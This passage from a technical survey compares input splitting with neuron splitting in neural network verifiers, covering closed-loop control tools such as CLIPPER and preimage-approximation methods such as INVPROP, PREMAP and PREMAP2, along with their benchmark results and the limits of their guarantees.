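Input splits also help with conditions that have to hold only in part of the box. A Lyapunov proof typically covers the region where V is below some limit ρ, which is rarely a box. The verifier therefore proves that every state in a surrounding box either has V(x) ≥ ρ or meets the stability conditions. Different states satisfy different alternatives, and splitting the state space helps separate them. If V is at least ρ throughout a smaller box, the verifier can discard that box without bounding the controller's effect.

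The number of boxes can still be very large, so Clip-and-Verify's savings on Lyapunov problems matter here. Another way to reduce the work is to train the controller and V on the verifier's bounds, splitting the training boxes whose bounds remain too loose. For a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor, this produced a system that took a fifth as long to verify as one trained on counterexamples. Li and colleagues mention neuron splitting as an alternative but do not report how it compares with input splitting on control problems.

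### Splits in closed-loop systems

Akinwande and colleagues come closer to such a comparison with CLIPPER, which can split both system states and controller neurons. They tested it on 12 problems from a competition for systems with neural controllers. CLIPPER proved six of the eight true properties and computed the set of reachable states for all four false ones. CORA, the next best tool, completed eight of the 12 problems.

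CLIPPER accepts smooth activations. Two older tools, which encode the whole system as a mixed-integer program, could handle only four problems, mainly because they require ReLU controllers. CLIPPER proved a property of a rigid body's rotation under a sigmoid controller in 3.5 seconds, and two properties of robot navigation under controllers with a tanh output. It failed on a quadrotor with a sigmoid controller and on a spacecraft docking problem with a tanh controller.

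CLIPPER never chose a neuron split on these problems. Akinwande and colleagues explain that most of the relaxation error comes from the model of the physical system, because the controllers are small. In one vehicle problem, where the controller has 500 ReLUs, only seven neurons were unstable in the first bounding pass.

CLIPPER's scoring rule may also have contributed. It scores each possible split by how quickly the bound changes with the value at that point in the system. Like Neurify's gradient ranking, the score does not measure how much relaxation error a split would remove. Akinwande and colleagues did not test a version that was forced to split neurons, so it is unclear whether such splits would have helped.

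They compared splitting the state at any time step with splitting only the initial state, which is ordinary input splitting. Both versions stopped after producing 96 subproblems. The table shows the volume of the final set of reachable states, where smaller is better.

| System | Volume, any time step | Volume, initial state only | Time, any time step | Time, initial state only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
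| Vehicle | 5.40 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.39 × 10⁻⁶ | 107.9 s | 86.1 s |
| Rotating body | 2.71 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.53 × 10⁻⁷ | 2,619 s | 2,272 s |

Splitting at later steps reduced the volume by 27% for the vehicle but took 25% longer, and reduced it by 40% for the rotating body but took 15% longer. Given the same time, input splitting could have produced more subproblems and made the difference in volume smaller. An advantage for later splits is still plausible, because the effect of splitting the initial state has to pass through every earlier step before it narrows a later state, and each step adds error.

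Neuron splits may matter more when the controller is large. Akinwande and colleagues also studied an emergency braking system whose controller takes images as input. Earlier work had divided the system's states into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 undecided. CLIPPER's approach settled 1,116 of these, nearly all with a simple braking-distance calculation that does not analyse the network. Akinwande and colleagues expect the remaining 2,752 cells to need neuron splits as well, but have not yet tested this.

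## Approximating the set of inputs that produce a given output

A single counterexample refutes a property, even if the property holds on all but a few inputs in the box. A developer may still want to know which inputs are safe and what share of the box they fill. The preimage of a condition, such as f(x) ≥ 0, is the set of all inputs in the box whose outputs satisfy it.

Verifiers compute an under-approximation of the preimage, which lies entirely within it, or an over-approximation, which contains all of it. Every input in an under-approximation therefore satisfies the condition, and every input outside an over-approximation violates it. Both are usually unions of polytopes, which are bounded regions with flat sides, and each subproblem contributes one polytope.

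### From output bounds to regions of the input

A backward pass over a subproblem gives linear bounds L(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ U(x) for the inputs in it. Any of these inputs with L(x) ≥ 0 also satisfies f(x) ≥ 0, so it belongs to the preimage. Such inputs form a polytope that under-approximates the preimage within the subproblem. The inputs with U(x) ≥ 0 form a polytope that over-approximates it, much as CORA encloses the unsafe inputs. If the output condition consists of several inequalities, each one adds a half-space constraint to both polytopes.

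This goal changes which splits are useful. A proof requires the lowest value of L on each subproblem to reach zero, whereas an under-approximation grows whenever L becomes non-negative on more of the box. A split that raises the lowest value from −5 to −4 adds nothing to the under-approximation if L is still negative everywhere. Another split can leave the lowest value unchanged but add a large volume.

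The two-ReLU network f(x) = 1 + m + x1 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) with m = 0 shows that input splitting can closely approximate the set of inputs satisfying a property even when it cannot prove the property for the whole region. Input splitting never proves f ≥ 0 because the bound stays negative at the four corners, but in each corner square the bound is negative on only half the area. If each round halves both inputs and divides only the unfinished squares, then after three rounds 28 boxes cover about 97% of the input region.

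### An exact preimage from one neuron split

Neuron splits can produce the exact preimage where input splits only approach it. Take

f(x) = x1 − ReLU(x1 + x2)

on the box where both inputs run from −1 to 1. This function equals the smaller of x1 and −x2, so the preimage of f ≥ 0 is the square with x1 ≥ 0 and x2 ≤ 0, which has an area of 1. Without any split, the upper line of the ReLU gives

f(x) ≥ x1 − [(x1 + x2)/2 + 1] = (x1 − x2)/2 − 1,

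which is non-negative only at the corner (1, −1). The under-approximation has no area.

Splitting the neuron divides the whole preimage into two triangles. Where x1 + x2 ≤ 0, f is exactly x1, and the condition x1 ≥ 0 leaves the triangle with corners (0, 0), (0, −1) and (1, −1). Where x1 + x2 ≥ 0, f is exactly −x2, and the condition x2 ≤ 0 leaves the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, −1).

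**Splitting the inputs.** With x1 between 0 and 1, the pre-activation runs from −1 to 2, and

f(x) ≥ x1 − 2(x1 + x2 + 1)/3 = (x1 − 2x2 − 2)/3.

This bound is non-negative on a triangle with an area of 1/4, and the other half of the box adds no area. Cutting x2 at zero as well produces four boxes, one of which is the preimage, but the bound on that box is (x1 − x2 − 1)/2, which is non-negative on only half of it. Further cuts always leave a box in the preimage that touches the point (0, 0), and the bound misses half of that box, so the missing area shrinks quickly but never reaches zero.

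Over-approximating the preimage is easier. On the undivided box, the upper bound x1 − α(x1 + x2) gives a region twice the size of the preimage for every slope α between 0 and 1. After a single split at x1 = 0, α = 1 gives exactly the preimage on the right half, and α = 0 leaves only an edge of the left half.

### INVPROP: using the output condition to bound the inputs

*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix et al., 2023) presents INVPROP, which computes over-approximations of the preimage. For a chosen direction c, INVPROP computes a lower bound on c·x over all inputs x in the preimage. This bound defines a half-space that contains the preimage, and the intersection of many such half-spaces is the over-approximation.

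Ordinary bounding passes cannot use a condition on the output to bound the input. INVPROP includes the condition through a multiplier γ ≥ 0, much as β-CROWN includes split constraints. For every input with f(x) ≥ 0,

c·x ≥ c·x − γf(x),

so the minimum of the right-hand side over the box is a valid lower limit. INVPROP also uses the output condition to narrow the ranges of hidden neurons. The ranges in one layer then depend on later layers as well as earlier ones, so INVPROP has to go through the layers repeatedly. Its computation grows with the square of the network's depth if it tightens every layer.

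In one test, Kotha and colleagues used a two-input classifier meant to recognise data unlike its training data. The preimage of "familiar data" was not convex, meaning that a straight line between two of its points could pass outside it. Without dividing the box, the over-approximation had 4.39 times the preimage's volume. A mixed-integer program, which avoids the ReLU relaxation, still gave a ratio of 1.47 and took 1,562 seconds. INVPROP with the box divided into four reached a ratio of 1.14 in 12 seconds.

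Besides reducing relaxation error, input splitting therefore lets a union of convex pieces follow a shape here that no single convex region can match. INVPROP splits only inputs, and Kotha and colleagues warn that this might not scale to many dimensions.

### How PREMAP refines an approximation

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PREMAP*, compute both kinds of approximation and use estimated volume to guide the search. For an under-approximation, PREMAP works as follows:

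1. Compute linear lower bounds on the undivided box and turn them into a polytope.
2. Sample random inputs in each subproblem. Estimate the volume still missing as the subproblem's volume times the difference between the share of samples in the preimage and the share in the polytope.
3. Take the subproblem with the largest missing volume and divide it with an input split or a neuron split.
4. Compute and optimise new bounds for both parts, and replace the old polytope with the two new ones.
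5. Stop when the estimated volume of all the polytopes reaches a target, such as 90% of the preimage's estimated volume, or when the iterations run out.

For an over-approximation, PREMAP uses upper bounds and reduces the excess volume instead. Stopping early still leaves a valid approximation in both cases.

**Choosing an input.** PREMAP bounds both halves of every possible input cut, as BaBSB does. If L_a and L_b are the resulting lower bounds, V is the subproblem's volume and x_1, …, x_N are the samples, the score is

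(V/N) Σ [σ(L_a(x_j)) + σ(L_b(x_j))], where σ is the sigmoid.

When there are several inequalities, L is replaced by the smallest of their bounds. PREMAP picks the input with the highest score for an under-approximation and the one with the lowest score for an over-approximation.

The smooth function σ gives a higher score to a split that brings the bound closer to zero, even if no sample has a non-negative bound yet. Counting the samples with a non-negative bound would estimate the volume more directly, but early polytopes are often empty, so every input would score zero. On three control tasks, using σ reduced the number of polytopes in under-approximations by 44% on average and the time by 51%, compared with an earlier rule based on volume alone.

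PREMAP splits the unstable ReLU whose active and inactive input regions are closest in volume. It estimates these volumes by running the samples through the network once. This rule balances the subproblems but doesn't account for how much relaxation error the split removes.

The user chooses one kind of split for the whole run, and Zhang and colleagues recommend the usual rule based on the number of inputs. Unlike the scores in BernBRS, the scores for the two kinds would not be comparable even if a run allowed both, because one estimates the volume covered after a split and the other measures balance.

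**Optimising the bounds.** After each split, PREMAP adjusts the slopes α of the lower lines and the multipliers β of the neuron constraints by gradient ascent. A verifier would raise the lowest value of L, but PREMAP maximises

(V/N) Σ σ(L(x_j)),

with a smooth approximation of the minimum if there are several inequalities. The multipliers can matter a great deal. On a digit classifier where every pixel could change by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, they reduced the number of polytopes from 247 to 40. For changes of up to 0.09, they raised the coverage, which is the approximation's volume divided by the preimage's, from 17% to 75%. In the over-approximation tests they stayed close to zero and had almost no effect.

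The boundary of a neuron in a later layer can bend, so PREMAP describes it with a lower and an upper linear bound on the pre-activation. Zhang and colleagues add that any plane between these two bounds can separate the polytopes. Such a plane keeps them disjoint, but it could place an input in the wrong case, where the lower bound on f may not hold.

### Input splits and neuron splits compared

Zhang and colleagues compared input splitting with neuron splitting on small neural controllers, looking for the states in which each controller chooses a particular action. The Cartpole controller balances a pole on a cart and has four inputs and 128 hidden ReLUs. The Lunar Lander controller lands a spacecraft and has eight inputs and 128 ReLUs. The Dubins Rejoin controller steers an aircraft back to its leader and has eight inputs and 512 ReLUs. They aimed for an under-approximation with 75% coverage.

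| Task | Polytopes, input splits | Polytopes, neuron splits | Coverage, input / neuron | Time, input / neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 3 | 106 | 78.0% / 75.3% | 4.2 / 12.6 s |
| Lunar Lander | 36 | 134 | 75.1% / 75.1% | 35.1 / 14.2 s |
| Dubins Rejoin | 2 | 226 | 94.5% / 75.0% | 3.6 / 34.9 s |

Input splits needed far fewer polytopes than neuron splits on every task. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to one input split being able to stabilise many ReLUs at once. On Lunar Lander, neuron splits were still faster, because testing every possible input split takes time.

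But the experiment favours input splits, because PREMAP chose inputs by measuring bounds and neurons only by balance. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) introduced a successor, PREMAP2, with a better way of choosing neurons. In tests of random combinations of ten scores, the balance score was associated with slower progress. PREMAP2 instead combines four measures of relaxation error, three of them weighted by the neuron's effect on the output bound.

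PREMAP2 also draws new samples when a subproblem has too few left, and it uses each neuron split to narrow the ranges of earlier layers and inputs, as relaxed clipping does. In tests on image classifiers that switched off one part at a time, the new scores helped the most and the tighter ranges had only a minor effect.

The next table shows results for the same controllers on wider input regions. The input-split results come from Zhang and colleagues. The neuron-split results are averages over ten runs by Björklund and colleagues, with a ten-minute limit. Each entry gives the number of subproblems, the coverage and the time.

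| Task | PREMAP, input splits | PREMAP, neuron splits | PREMAP2, neuron splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 66, 75.5%, 31 s | 4,662, 26.6%, 600 s | 16, 77.6%, 21 s |
| Lunar Lander | 67, 75.1%, 48 s | 4,930, 48.8%, 600 s | 172, 75.0%, 30 s |
| Dubins Rejoin | 211, 75.1%, 183 s | 3,725, 0.0%, 600 s | 1,421, 46.5%, 596 s |

With the original rule, neuron splitting failed on all three tasks. With PREMAP2's changes, it needed fewer subproblems than input splitting on Cartpole and less time on Lunar Lander, although the times may have been measured on different computers. Input splitting was still clearly better on Dubins Rejoin, which has as many inputs as Lunar Lander but four times as many ReLUs. The number of inputs alone therefore did not determine which split was better, even among these small controllers.

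Zhang and colleagues used only neuron splits on the digit classifier, which has 784 inputs. With that many inputs, bounding both halves of every possible input split can exceed a graphics processor's memory. But some of the properties vary very few pixels. When only the 16 pixels in a central 4 × 4 patch could change, 678 polytopes covered just 43% of the preimage. Input splitting might have been practical with so few varying inputs, but they do not report trying it.

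Björklund and colleagues tested patches of this kind by changing 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels in colour images of traffic signs, so between 27 and 108 inputs varied. One of the tools they compared, from *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024), splits only inputs. The table shows the share of under-approximations that reached 90% coverage within ten minutes, leaving out problems that needed no splits.

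| Network | PREMAP2, neuron splits | PREMAP, neuron splits | Boetius and colleagues, input splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 79% | 32% | 4% |
| Convolutional | 68% | 30% | 5% |

This favours neuron splits at a few dozen varying inputs, but the tools also differ in how they compute and optimise their bounds.

### Proving that a proportion of inputs is safe

An under-approximation can support a statement such as "at least 90% of the inputs in this box are safe". The polytopes do not overlap, so their volumes can be added, and the property holds if the total is at least 90% of the box. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of this requirement, PREMAP's polytopes covered 90.8% of the box for a collision avoidance network after 5.6 seconds, and 90.0% for the Cartpole and Lunar Lander controllers after 12 and 429 seconds.

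With neuron splits, PREMAP can in principle also refute such a statement. Once it has fixed every unstable ReLU, the polytopes are the exact preimage, so a total below 90% means that the statement is false. Input splits alone do not guarantee an exact preimage after finitely many splits, as the one-ReLU example showed.

When PREMAP uses random samples to guide its search, an unlucky sample can lead to a poor split or a loose bound, but every polytope still contains only safe inputs. PREMAP also estimates the final volume from random samples, which weakens the guarantee because Zhang and colleagues' soundness proof assumes exact volumes. With 10,000 samples, an estimate near 90% has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, so a reported 90.0% does not prove that the true share is at least 90%.

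Sampling error matters even more for claims about every input. On a digit classifier with pixel changes of up to 0.04, α,β-CROWN had not returned an answer after 267 seconds. PREMAP took three seconds to produce two polytopes that covered 100% of the input box, up to sampling error. This does not prove robustness, because a region that spans half of each pixel's range fills only 1/2^784 of the box, and random samples would almost certainly miss it even if every point in it were a counterexample.

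Computing the proportion exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents a method whose guarantee for each region is probabilistic. The method keeps a box if ln δ/ln R random inputs from it all satisfy the condition, which gives confidence 1 − δ that at least a fraction R of the box does. With R = 0.99 and δ = 0.001, this takes 688 inputs. Unlike PREMAP's polytopes, such a box may contain inputs that violate the condition.

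Boetius and colleagues avoid sampling by dividing the input region into boxes, whose probabilities are easier to compute than those of general polytopes. Their lower and upper limits on the share of safe inputs hold with certainty. Björklund and colleagues compared this approach with PREMAP2 on the task of determining how often a network with two hidden neurons predicts a high income for men and for women.

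PREMAP2 split both neurons and obtained the exact preimage, so its lower and upper estimates for men were the same, 0.695 on average. The box method proved that the true value lies between 0.678 and 0.688. PREMAP2's average was outside this range because its volume estimates varied from run to run, with a standard deviation of 0.015. Splitting neurons removed the error in the region's shape, but the remaining sampling error was larger than the gap between the bounds from input splitting.

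On a larger network with 15 hidden neurons, PREMAP2 finished in about half a minute, while the box method still had wide bounds when it reached its ten-minute limit. Björklund and colleagues conclude that this network always exceeds the permitted difference of 0.15 between men and women. Their average estimates do not quite support that, because the lower estimate for men is 0.669 and the upper estimate for women is 0.532, a difference of 0.137. PREMAP2 can also compute confidence intervals for its volumes, which would show how much sampling error could change such a comparison.
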